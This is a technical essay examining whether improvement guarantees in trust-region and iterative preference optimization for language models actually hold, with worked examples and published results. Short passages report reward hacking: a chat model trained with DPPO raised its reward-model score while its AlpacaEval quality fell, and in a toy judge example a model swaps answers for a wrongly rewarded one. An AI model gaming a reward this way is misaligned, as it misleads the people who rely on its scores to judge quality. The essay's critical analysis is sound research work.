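This lower bound equals V(π) at the current policy, so maximizing it can't lower the value. The method doesn't need to find the maximum, because any policy whose lower bound exceeds V(π) is a certified improvement. Such a policy nearly always exists. The surrogate gain shrinks in proportion to the step size and the penalty shrinks with its square, so some small step has a positive net gain unless no direction improves the surrogate.

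"Small enough" turns out to be very small. Moving by α raises the surrogate by at most 2α$A_{\max}$/(1 − γ). Setting this against the penalty, the theorem can certify an update only if

$$\alpha < \frac{1-\gamma}{2\gamma},$$

whatever the rewards are. At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.005, so no update that moves more than half a percent of the probability in any state can qualify. In the KL version, with the constant that Schulman and colleagues use, the limit is a divergence of about 0.000013.

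The practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), used γ = 0.99 and allowed an average KL divergence of 0.01 per update, nearly 800 times the limit. The theorem's guarantee therefore does not cover an update that uses the full allowance, no matter how good the data are.

### What the practical algorithm gives up

| In the proof | In TRPO |
|---|---|
| A penalty on KL divergence | A fixed limit on KL divergence and no penalty |
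| The largest divergence in any state | The average over the states in the data |
| Exact advantages | Estimates from sampled runs |
| The exact maximum | An approximate search direction, then shorter and shorter steps until the surrogate improves |

The change from a penalty to a limit matters most for the guarantee. The proof requires the surrogate to rise by more than the penalty, but TRPO requires only that it rise, so the true value could fall even if every advantage were exact. Schulman and colleagues leave out sampling error for simplicity, noting that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. They also report that without shortening steps, as in the last row, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined performance.

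A limit on the average divergence still allows a large change in a rarely visited state. With a limit of 0.01, a state that accounts for 1% of visits can have a divergence of 1 if the divergence is zero everywhere else. Li and colleagues use the same kind of example to prove that no limit on the average implies any limit on the maximum. Schulman and colleagues compared the two constraints on a pole-balancing task with a six-parameter policy, the only task on which the maximum was practical to compute. The policy learned somewhat more slowly when the maximum was constrained, and they conclude that constraining the average has a similar effect. This is reasonable evidence about learning speed, but an experiment with so few parameters gives little chance to see the policy go wrong in a rare state.

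The wider experiments support the algorithm. TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk in simulation, while a similar algorithm with a fixed penalty never learned to hop or walk forward. But the published curves are averages over five runs, and an average can rise steadily while some runs fall, so checking for monotone improvement would require the separate runs.

### Replacing the maximum with an average in the proof

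Achiam (2016), in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration*, narrowed the gap from the other side, by proving a bound that contains the average divergence:

$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\!\left[\bar A(s) - \frac{2\gamma M}{1-\gamma}\, D_{TV}(s)\right].$$

Here $D_{TV}(s)$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s, and M is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's average advantage. The proof uses a lemma that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most a multiple of the *average* change in the policy. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses the same lemma.

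Achiam's penalty can be much smaller than the older one. Suppose an update moves half of the policy's probability in one state that accounts for 0.1% of visits, and 0.001 of it in every other state. The older penalty is proportional to 4 × 0.5², or 1 (in units of $A_{\max}$). The average total variation is 0.0015 and M is at most 1 in the same units, so Achiam's penalty is at most 0.003. But M is still a maximum over states, so it can't be calculated from a sample.

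This bound let Achiam limit how much return a single TRPO update can lose. If the surrogate doesn't fall and the average KL divergence is at most 0.01, the average total variation distance is at most 0.071. At γ = 0.99, the loss is then at most 1,400 × M. If returns range from 0 to 100, the bound rules out no possible loss once M is above about 0.07.

Achiam's own algorithm never changes the policy when γ is above 0.5. M depends on the new policy, which makes it awkward to optimize, so the algorithm replaces it with $A_{\max}$. The penalty becomes 2γ$A_{\max}D_{TV}$/(1 − γ), while the average advantage in any state is at most 2$A_{\max}D_{TV}$. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is at least 99 times any possible gain. For every γ above 0.5 it outweighs the gain, so the best choice is to keep the current policy. The theorem that values never fall is still true, because an unchanged policy keeps the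 same values. Achiam warns that a worst-case constant may make the steps too conservative and suggests a rough estimate instead, which could allow the policy to get worse.

### Clipping in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which dates from 2017, is simpler to run than TRPO, and Qi and colleagues describe it as the dominant algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. It has neither a penalty nor a limit on divergence. For each sampled token, it takes the ratio $r_t$ of the new probability to the old one and maximizes

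$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \min\big(r_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and clip() replaces values outside the range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its ratio passes 1.2. The objective then gives no reason to raise its probability further. It doesn't pull the probability back, and since all tokens share the same network, updates for other tokens can push it further still.

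PPO's ratio $r_t$ is linked to the theory because total variation equals half the average of |$r_t$ − 1| over the old policy's tokens. PPO checks only one sampled token, which gives a very noisy estimate of that average. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token that goes from probability 0.0001 to 0.01 has a ratio of 100, so clipping applies, although only about 0.01 of probability has moved. Another token in their example drops from 0.99 to 0.80, which moves 0.19 of probability, but its ratio of 0.808 is within the permitted range.

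In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether algorithms in this family behave as their theory predicts. They examined gradient estimates, value predictions, the shape of the objective and whether the trust region held, and found that the algorithms often departed from the theory. PPO's long record of good results is therefore a reason to use it, but not evidence for a monotone improvement guarantee.

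### Why long responses make the bound so loose

A language model has no natural discount factor, because the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response. The length T takes over the role of 1/(1 − γ). Let α be the largest total variation at any single token, and suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. By token t, the text so far can differ between the two policies by a total variation of up to (t − 1)α. The new policy's average advantage at that token is at most 2α. Together these allow an error of 4α²(t − 1), and the sum over all tokens is

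$$|\text{error}| \;\le\; 2T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 \;\le\; T(T-1)\,\delta,$$

where δ is the largest KL divergence at any token. If a response is twice as long, the bound is four times as large. This is the source of the figure of 1,677 for 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001.

Part of the excess comes from the formula (t − 1)α, which gives a total variation of 29 at the last of those 4,096 tokens, even though total variation can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues instead start from KL divergence, which adds up over tokens, so the text before token t differs by at most (t − 1)δ in KL divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation is then at most √((t − 1)δ/2), which is 0.45 at the last token. Summing again gives (4/3)T^(3/2)δ. Another family of bounds uses the divergence between whole responses, which can be much smaller than an estimate based on the worst token.

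| Bound | Growth with length | Value at 4,096 tokens, δ = 0.0001 | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | none |
| Adding up KL | T^(3/2) | 35.0 | none |
| Whole-response KL | T | 8.2 | KL of 0.01 over the whole response |
| Whole-response total variation | T | 4.1 | total variation of 0.05 over the whole response, 0.005 at any token |

The last two rows assume that the policy moves far less on average than at its worst token. A whole-response KL divergence of 0.01 averages 0.0000024 per token, about one fortieth of δ. If every token moved by the full 0.0001, the best bound in the table would be 35.

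Li and colleagues describe the result as the first "non-vacuous" improvement guarantee for long responses. Their theorem applies the term whenever the KL divergence stays below δ in every context the model can reach. They illustrate the result with the 4.1 in the last row, which they present as a 409-fold improvement. It is a real improvement, but a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1 on average. In this example, the two policies differ by a total variation of 0.05 over whole responses, so average reward can change by at most 0.05. An update would qualify for the guarantee only if its estimated gain exceeded 4.1, about 80 times the largest possible gain.

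At this length, the T^(3/2) bound is below 1 only when δ is under about 0.0000029. An update of that size can change the average reward by at most √(Tδ/2), or 0.077, which is well below the bound. The bound falls below √(Tδ/2) only when δ is under about 0.000000017, and the update can then change the average reward by at most 0.006.

### Trust Region Masking

All these bounds depend on the worst token in any reachable context. Li and colleagues argue that dropping individual bad tokens from the training objective can't restore the guarantee, because the two policies are just as far apart afterwards. Their method, Trust Region Masking, drops whole responses:

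1. When the model generates a response, store the full set of token probabilities at each position.
2. During training, compute the current model's probabilities at the same positions and the exact KL divergence at each one.
3. If the largest of these exceeds a threshold, give the whole response zero weight.
4. Average the gradient over the original number of responses, including the rejected ones.

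The two sets of probabilities can differ even before any training step. Developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and small rounding differences between them add up. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parts for each token, a rounding difference can change which parts process a token and drastically change the resulting probabilities. So the "old policy" in the theorem is the model as the generating program runs it. The distance between the old policy and the trained model is then not zero even if training changes nothing, so the argument that the bound can't be negative at the starting point fails.

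Li and colleagues acknowledge that masking has the same weakness as dropping tokens. If the divergence is below the threshold in every reachable context, there is nothing to mask, and if it isn't, the error bound doesn't apply. A low rejection rate doesn't limit the damage, because rejected responses can carry a very large weight in the true objective. They still use the mask to test the condition and to remove the most destructive updates. For the test, they recommend checking that the acceptance rate stays above 70%. But the condition covers every context, so a single rejected response shows that it fails, and the theorem doesn't cover a run at 70% acceptance even though the run may be healthy.

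They also offer a guarantee that doesn't need the condition. It takes the estimated gain on accepted responses and subtracts three terms: a limit on the estimate's error, the share of rejected responses, and the whole-response total variation. A positive remainder would certify an improvement, but the remainder can never be positive. With rewards between 0 and 1, the true gain on accepted responses is at most the whole-response total variation, so the estimated gain is at most that total variation plus the error limit, both of which the formula subtracts.

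The experiments test a separate matter, whether masking stabilizes training. Li and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on mathematics problems and evaluated it on AIME25, a set of competition problems. With ordinary PPO clipping, the gap between the generating and training programs grew and the score got worse. With masking, the gap stayed small and the score rose, whether the threshold was 0.05 on the worst token or 0.001 on the average. Thresholds twice as loose failed when used alone but worked in combination. The threshold of 0.05 is 500 times the δ in the numerical illustration, and for 4,096 tokens it would put the classical bound at about 840,000.

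Masking also removes long responses more often than short ones. If each token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, about 66% of 4,096-token responses are kept, but only about 19% of 16,384-token ones. Li and colleagues propose averaged criteria that largely remove this bias but give weaker guarantees.

### A trust region measured in probability moved

Qi and colleagues derive two bounds for language models. One is the T² bound above. The other has an average in place of the maximum and no explicit dependence on length:

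$$V(\pi') - V(\pi) \;\ge\; L' - 4\xi \bar D,$$

where L′ is the estimated gain, ξ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $\bar D$ is the expected sum of the total variation over all tokens in a response. They describe it as tighter for long responses, which is true, but it can never certify an improvement. The estimated gain is an average of the reward times the sum of ($r_t$ − 1), and the average of |$r_t$ − 1| at a token is twice the total variation there. L′ is therefore at most 2ξ$\bar D$, half of what the formula subtracts. Replacing a maximum with an average has the same cost here as in Achiam's algorithm.

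That leaves the T² bound, which can certify an update only if the total variation is below 1/(T − 1) at every token. In their largest experiments, responses could be up to 16,384 tokens long, so the limit would be about 0.00006, but they used a threshold of 0.2.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's test on the ratio with a test on how much probability has moved. It blocks an update at a token if it would push the ratio further from 1 and the measured divergence already exceeds the threshold. To save memory, the standard version measures only the change in the sampled token's own probability. This measurement never overstates the total variation, but it can miss probability shifting among the other tokens. A version that tracks the 20 likeliest tokens performed about equally well.

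Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed, even with very small learning rates. Methods also collapsed if they measured distance from probabilities recomputed by the training program, instead of from those of the generating program, as the theorem requires. DPPO came close to a perfect score. The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize an unstable method. Blocking updates that lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a badly scored response was enough, and these made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A cutoff of 0.8 was too loose to stabilize the method.

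This is a good reason to use some kind of trust region, and it fits the general idea that large updates make old data unreliable. But the thresholds come from experiments, and the theorems would allow none of these updates. A developer who cites the theory should be able to give the largest per-token divergence, the response length and the resulting penalty for an actual run, alongside the estimated gain.

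### Where the reward enters

The penalties in all these bounds cover only the error from changing the policy, not errors in the reward. Achiam proved one result that can be extended to wrong rewards. It allows any estimate of the advantages if the penalty in each state grows by $2c(s)D_{TV}(s)$, where $c(s)$ is the largest error in the estimated advantage of any action in that state. Achiam intended this for learned value functions, but the algebra is the same if the error comes from a judge.

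In the Australian chatbot example, replacing every "I don't know" with "Sydney" moved 0.1 of probability and raised the judge's average by 0.07. The judge's advantages are wrong by as much as 0.6, so the correction is 2 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12. This guarantees that true quality falls by at most 0.05, and it falls by exactly that amount. A smaller step, as in conservative policy iteration, would only slow the decline. Computing the correction requires the judge's worst error in every state, and a developer would need the true qualities to find it.

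Qi and colleagues met this problem when they trained a 4-billion-parameter chat model with DPPO against a learned reward model. The reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later versions of the model scored lower on AlpacaEval 2.0. They attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better work, and they report the version from step 150. Its length-adjusted win rate was 80.9%, up from 59.4% before training. They could tell which version to keep from AlpacaEval, but not from the trust region or the reward.

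## Checking a claim from iterative preference optimization

Trust-region bounds become vacuous for long responses because every token can change the text that follows. Iterative preference optimization avoids this problem by treating a whole response as a single action. Its proof takes only a few lines, but it establishes a weaker guarantee, which is that each new model wins at least half of its comparisons with the model before it.

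### The training loop

In each round, developers sample several responses per prompt from the current model. The preference oracle compares these responses, and the developers train the next model on the comparisons. The next round usually uses new prompts.

In Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), Rosset and colleagues use large batches of about 20,000 prompts or more per round, which they consider essential to their claim of monotonic improvement. They argue that after one small gradient step, the model may still be far from the update that the proof describes. With a fixed dataset, it isn't clear what a new round would be.

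### Why the exact update beats its predecessor

DNO gives every response y a score r(y), which is the probability that the oracle prefers y to a random response from the current policy $\pi_t$. The exponential update then raises the probability of high-scoring responses:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(r(y)/\eta\big),$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1 and a larger η means a smaller step.

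In the Australian chatbot example, the old policy gives "Canberra" 0.6, "Sydney" 0.3 and "I don't know" 0.1. Suppose the oracle prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney" with probability 0.95, "Canberra" to "I don't know" with probability 0.9, and "I don't know" to "Sydney" with probability 0.8. The scores are then 0.675 for "Canberra", 0.20 for "Sydney" and 0.35 for "I don't know". With η = 1, the update changes their probabilities to 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, and the new policy wins 54.4% of comparisons with the old one.

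The proof that this always works has four lines. KL(p, q) stands for the average of ln(p/q), weighted by p.

1. For any policy π, let $\ell(\pi) = P(\pi \succ \pi_t) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$. This is the win rate over the current policy minus a charge for moving away from it.
2. Staying put has a value of 0.5, because a policy wins half of its comparisons with itself and the charge is zero.
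3. Substituting the formula for π* gives $\ell(\pi) = \eta \ln Z - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. KL is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so no policy has a higher ℓ than π*.
4. Therefore ℓ(π*) is at least 0.5, which means that
$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t) \;\ge\; 0.5 + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*, \pi_t).$$

For the chatbot, this guarantees a win rate of 52.2%. The true win rate is higher because the proof discards a term. Substituting $\pi = \pi_t$ into line 3 gives the exact win rate, which is 0.5 plus η times the sum of KL(π*, $\pi_t$) and KL($\pi_t$, π*). For small steps, the margin above 0.5 is roughly the variance of the scores divided by η.

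If a single quality score determines the preferences, the exact update guarantees more than the theorem states. It multiplies the probabilities of better responses by larger factors, so quality can't fall on average. In the example, average quality rises from 0.65 to 0.74. The update can't produce a model that wins 60% of comparisons while its average quality drops, and gains in quality add up from round to round.

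### What has to be exact

The proof assumes the scores are known, but computing one would require comparing a response with everything else the model might write. In their experiments, Rosset and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt, added one written by GPT-4-Turbo, and asked GPT-4-Turbo to rate all six on a 6-point scale. In their largest run, the ratings cost about $34,000 per round. Ratings on a single scale can't form a cycle, so the practical version can't represent the intransitive preferences that motivated the theory.

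The practical version also changes the training step. In the theory, the model learns that the better of two responses should win with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). Scores lie between 0 and 1, so this is at most σ(1), or 0.73. The practical version keeps only pairs with a clear gap in ratings, applies the DPO loss and treats the preference as certain. Rosset and colleagues argue that clear gaps and a larger η make this a reasonable approximation. That may be right, but their proof about win rate covers the theoretical update, not the one they used in training.

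In *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO), Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) avoid estimating the scores by using a loss that needs only one yes-or-no comparison per pair. They prove that, with unlimited data, the exact update minimizes this loss. The proof requires both responses to come directly from the current policy, but in their experiments they sampled eight responses and trained on the best and the worst, which breaks that condition.

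A network trained on finite data will also miss the exact update. The win rate drops by at most the total variation between the fitted policy and the exact one, so the chatbot's guarantee holds if that distance is below 0.044. Rosset and colleagues prove that the squared distance, averaged over prompts, shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of comparisons. They assume that some setting of the network's parameters reproduces the exact update. They also leave the constant in the bound unspecified, so a developer can't use the bound to calculate how many comparisons are enough.

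The required accuracy rises as training succeeds. Once a model's responses are all about equally good, their scores lie close to 0.5. If the typical difference from 0.5 is 0.05, the margin at η = 1 is 0.0025. Fitting the update that closely would take about 300 times as many comparisons as in the chatbot example, other things being equal. The guarantee is therefore least likely to be valid in late rounds.

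### Coverage, and what the 2026 result adds

The number of comparisons also depends on *coverage*, which is how often the training data contain the responses that the target policy favours. Rosset and colleagues measure coverage with a coefficient that multiplies the squared error. In the worst case, if the target and fitted policies each assign a response 10% probability and the data contain it 0.1% of the time, the coefficient is 10,000.

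Sampling from the current policy limits this problem, because the exact update multiplies any response's probability by at most $e^{0.5/\eta}$. This bound is 1.65 at η = 1 but 148 at η = 0.1, so large steps need much more data. A response with zero probability stays at zero, so the update can't introduce an excellent response that the current model never produces. The GPT-4-Turbo answers in the DNO experiments partly make up for this by training the model on responses it would rarely produce.

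*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes during training with a form of DPO that draws fresh samples every round and keeps the original base model as the reference. If each batch is large enough, a round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter. The error then shrinks by a constant factor per round until it reaches a floor set by the batch size.

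They also prove that methods that sample only from the base model need at least about C/ε² comparisons in total, where C measures how poorly the base model covers the target and ε is the permitted error in the policy's parameters. Fresh sampling needs about C ln(R/ε) or R²/ε², whichever is larger, where R limits how far the target can be from the base model. Without constants and minor factors, C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1 give about 39,000 comparisons for fresh sampling and a million for sampling only from the base model.

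This is a strong argument for collecting new comparisons in every round, but it doesn't prove that every round helps. An upper bound on the distance to the target shrinks each round, but the actual distance can grow in some rounds while staying under the bound. The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, which exclude cycles, and policies that are linear in fixed features. Kim and colleagues also assume an exact oracle, and say that otherwise the model learns the preferences of whatever oracle it has.

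Kim and colleagues disagree with DNO's choice of starting point for the update. DNO measures each step from the previous round's model, so the exponential factors multiply. If the preferences come from a fixed reward, K rounds amount to one update with K times the reward, and the policy ends up giving only its highest-scoring response. Kim and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn the intended distribution. In *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, He, Yuan and Gu (2024) treat the highest-scoring response as the goal and prove that iterative DPO approaches it with an error that shrinks like 1/T after T rounds. Their bound also has a term for errors from limited data. If coverage and the batch size stay the same, that term grows in proportion to T, so beyond some point further rounds make the bound worse.

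Kim and colleagues tested their prediction on REBEL, a method that also starts each step from the previous model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for response length, rose to 43.8% in round 3, then fell to 43.6% and 42.9%. With 805 prompts, the sampling error of a single score is more than one point, so the decline fits the prediction but is weak evidence for it. The win rate of DPO with the base model as its fixed reference rose in all three rounds, from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4%.

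### Why wins over the predecessor need not add up

Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses from best to worst as B, A, C, another third as C, B, A, and the rest as A, C, B. Then two thirds prefer B to A, two thirds prefer C to B, and two thirds prefer A to C.

No response is best here, so theorists aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy. One always exists if policies can randomize. In this circle, the equilibrium is the uniform policy, which gives each response a probability of one third.

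Suppose each preference in the circle is certain, so B always beats A, C always beats B and A always beats C. The policy starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C. The scores are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.40. With η = 1, the exponential update gives 0.473, 0.347 and 0.180. The new policy beats its predecessor 51.0% of the time, as the theorem guarantees. But the distance from the equilibrium, KL(uniform, policy), grows from 0.070 to 0.075.

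In a balanced circle, every exact update increases the policy's distance from the equilibrium by KL(old policy, new policy), so any round that changes the policy moves it further away, regardless of the starting point. A smaller step slows this drift but can't reverse it.

After 15 such rounds, the policy gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.21, 0.16 and 0.63. Each round's policy beat its predecessor, with win rates of 51% to 52%, but the final policy wins only 45% of comparisons with the starting policy. It is also easier to beat. The best reply to it, always answering A, wins 74% of the time, compared with 65% for the best reply to the starting policy, always answering B.

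### Convergence of the average policy and of the last policy

An equal mixture of all 16 policies in this example does better than the last policy, since the best opponent against the mixture wins only 58% of the time. The policies circle around the equilibrium, so their errors partly cancel. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the same exponential update and guarantees that the average of its policies approaches the equilibrium, although the last policy may not. The result also applies to DNO, which in theory returns the average of the policies from its rounds.

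Rosset and colleagues call deploying such a mixture unrealistic, and their practical version returns the model from whichever round does best on validation data. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, also reject averages because they require storing and running every past model. But a developer can run just one saved model, picked at random, for each response. Storage is a bigger obstacle because the theory calls for so many rounds. SPO needs on the order of 100 rounds to ensure that no opponent wins more than 55% of the time, while most language model experiments stop after three to six.

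Other methods change the update so that the last policy converges. Nash-MD, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, and INPO both add a pull toward a fixed reference model, usually the starting model. INPO's exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{1-\tau/\eta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\tau/\eta}\; \exp\!\big(r(y)/\eta\big),$$

where τ sets the strength of the pull. Nash-MD differs mainly in the opponent, since it scores responses against a blend of the current and reference models. EGPO adds a look-ahead. It works out where an ordinary update would take the policy, then returns to the current policy and updates it using scores against the predicted one.

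The table shows one round of each idea on the circle, starting from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with η = 1. The reference policy is uniform, and the look-ahead row leaves out EGPO's pull toward the reference.

| Update | New policy | Win rate over predecessor | Distance from equilibrium (0.070 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (SPO, DNO) | 0.473, 0.347, 0.180 | 51.0% | 0.075 |
| Pull toward reference, τ = 0.1 (INPO) | 0.457, 0.352, 0.191 | 51.1% | 0.063 |
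| Look-ahead (EGPO) | 0.462, 0.349, 0.189 | 51.0% | 0.065 |

The win rates are almost identical, although one policy is spiralling outward and the other two inward. A developer who measures only wins over the previous round can't tell which is happening.

Zhou and colleagues compare the known guarantees, leaving out constants:

| Method | What converges | Target | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Average of all rounds | Equilibrium | Gap of ε after about 1/ε² rounds |
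| Nash-MD | Last policy | Equilibrium with a penalty for leaving the reference | Error of about 1/T after T rounds |
| INPO | Last policy | Same as Nash-MD | Error of about 1/T |
| EGPO | Last policy | Same as Nash-MD | Error shrinks by a constant factor per round |

EGPO can also reach the equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty, in about 1/ε rounds. If its scores contain random noise, it converges at the same speed but stops at a distance that depends on the amount of noise.

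The KL penalty weakens the target's guarantee. Zhang and colleagues note that their equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons if the KL terms are negligible. It can win less than half against an opponent that has moved far from the reference policy.

A round can even produce a policy that loses to the previous one. Suppose B always beats A, the current policy answers B 99% of the time, and the reference is split evenly. With τ = 0.5 and η = 1, the update lowers B to 94%, and the new policy wins only 47.6% of the time against the old one. The method is working correctly here, because the penalized equilibrium answers B only 73% of the time. A method can therefore guarantee convergence without guaranteeing that each new policy beats the last.

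INPO's bound is also very loose over a realistic number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy $\pi_T$ is at most 32C²/(τ²(T + 1)), where C is at least 1. With τ = 0.1 and C = 1, the bound after the three rounds they ran is 640. Their assumptions already keep the divergence below 20 in this case, and the bound doesn't improve on that until about round 160. Zhou and colleagues point out that nobody has verified one of those assumptions, which is that the policy never moves too far from the reference on any response.

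Most of these proofs assume that each response's probability can be adjusted separately, which a neural network can't do. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead analyses policies with a more realistic parametrization. It proves that the last policy of a simple self-play method converges with high probability, but also finds a possible stability problem. Its remedy, Nash Prox, runs the self-play updates inside a slower outer loop that keeps them stable.

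### How often model judges' preferences run in a circle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often an LLM judge's preferences are intransitive. They had the judge compare three models' responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, and showed every pair in both orders because judges often favour a response because of its position. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were intransitive on 4.0% of prompts when the three models differed clearly in strength and on 8.5% when they were similar.

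With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the preferences formed a circle 21% to 23% of the time in every case. Deciding the three comparisons by coin toss would produce a circle 25% of the time, so on this measure GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance. Both judges are old, and a stronger one may well do better than GPT-4-Turbo. Changing the prompt's wording is less promising, since *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work tried six prompt templates with limited success.

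When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no circular preferences among 20 whole models. A few appeared when they showed each pair only once, in random order. A training run therefore seems unlikely to return to an earlier model with a judge of this quality. The higher figure for similar models is still a concern because successive rounds usually produce similar models. Once the clear differences in quality are gone, circular preferences make up more of the remaining training signal.

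The INPO experiments don't show that allowing for circular preferences matters. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 42.6% when the preferences came from a model that compares two responses directly, and 37.6% when they came from a Bradley–Terry reward model. Zhang and colleagues see this as evidence for general preferences, but the comparison model was also more accurate on a standard test of judges, which could explain the gap even if no preferences were circular.

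### The DNO experiments

Rosset and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024 on Orca-2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters. The results are now mainly of historical interest, but they include figures for every round, so we can check whether the improvement was "monotonic". The longest run used about 100,000 new prompts in each of six rounds. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, and a model grades the answers from 1 to 10.

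| Round | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | MT-Bench | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.0% | 10.8% | 6.88 | 1,174 |
| 1 | 10.7% | 9.0% | 6.53 | 2,795 |
| 2 | 16.9% | 14.6% | 7.42 | 2,782 |
| 3 | 26.7% | 21.8% | 7.21 | 2,539 |
| 4 | 29.1% | 22.9% | 7.24 | 3,033 |
| 5 | 35.0% | 32.1% | 6.75 | 2,856 |
| 6 | 34.4% | 33.1% | 6.97 | 2,683 |

The AlpacaEval win rate rose for five rounds, and the small drop in the sixth is within sampling error. In round 1, however, the length-adjusted win rate and the MT-Bench score both fell below their starting values while responses more than doubled in length. MT-Bench peaked in round 2 but was below its starting value again by round 5, when AlpacaEval reached its highest score. Rosset and colleagues reasonably trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many questions. But their theorem concerns wins over the previous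 round's model, which neither benchmark measures; the wins they report are over GPT-4-Turbo.

In a shorter run of three rounds, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the judged tasks, fell from 0.635 at the start to 0.572, 0.562 and 0.542. The average over six such benchmarks rose from 0.652 to 0.675, so most other abilities held up or improved. The average response grew from 162 words to 671 after one round, then shrank to 361. Rosset and colleagues regard the jump in length as effort wasted on a misleading signal. The loss in mathematics isn't typical of this kind of training, because GSM8K scores rose slightly in the DPO runs of Kim and colleagues and by seven points with INPO.

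The loop itself seems to help. The three-round run reached an AlpacaEval win rate of 25.0%, compared with 18.2% for DPO on a fixed dataset. Rosset and colleagues also trained the original model in a single pass on all the pairs from the three rounds. That model's win rate was only about 18%, although its MT-Bench score was higher than the three-round model's. The win rates fit the theory's emphasis on responses from the current policy.

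GPT-4-Turbo judged both the training responses and the AlpacaEval comparisons, and its ratings shifted during training. It gave its own answers an average of 4.99 points before the first round of the shorter run, 4.62 before the second and 4.59 before the third, even though Rosset and colleagues had fixed those answers in advance. They don't know whether this shift is harmless or a sign of a deeper problem. One possible cause is that the judge saw all six responses side by side, so better competing responses could make the same answer look worse. The proof assumes that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on those two responses and the prompt, an assumption that may not hold for ratings like these.

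## Replacing the true oracle with a proxy: how much of the guarantee carries over

The proofs in the last three sections still hold when a judge supplies the scores, but their conclusions are then about the judge's scores. What they imply about true quality depends on how the judge's average error changes when the policy changes.

### The error identity

Treat a whole response y as one action, with true quality q(y) and judge's score $\hat q(y)$. The judge's error is $e(y) = \hat q(y) - q(y)$. If we average q = $\hat q$ − e under the new policy π′ and the old policy π, then subtract, we get

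$$\underbrace{V(\pi') - V(\pi)}_{\text{true gain}} \;=\; \underbrace{\hat V(\pi') - \hat V(\pi)}_{\text{proxy gain}} \;-\; \big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is the proxy objective. In the Australian chatbot example, the judge's errors are 0 for "Canberra", +0.8 for "Sydney" and −0.4 for "I don't know". Replacing every "I don't know" with "Sydney" raises the average error from 0.20 to 0.32, which turns the judge's gain of 0.07 into the true loss of 0.05 described earlier.

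A constant bias cancels, as it does in conservative policy iteration. The bias can differ from prompt to prompt, because training changes the responses and not the prompts. A judge that overrates every poem by a fixed amount and underrates every proof by a fixed amount therefore does no harm. Errors do harm when they favour some responses to a prompt over others and the update moves toward the favoured ones.

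The identity also holds for multi-step tasks, where the averages are taken over the discounted distribution of states and actions that each policy visits.

### Two bounds on the change in error

The change in average error is the sum of (π′(y) − π(y))·e(y) over all responses. The absolute changes in probability add up to twice the total variation (TV), so

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big| \;\le\; 2\, e_{\max}\, TV.$$

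Here $e_{\max}$ is the largest absolute error. We may first subtract a constant from every error to make $e_{\max}$ as small as possible. In the example, the bound is 0.12, which equals both Achiam's correction and the true change.

This bound can rarely certify an improvement. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the proxy gain is at most the total variation. The bound subtracts 2$e_{\max}$ times the total variation, so it can be positive only if $e_{\max}$ is below 0.5. A judge that is off by 0.5 or more on a single response fails this condition, however rare that response is.

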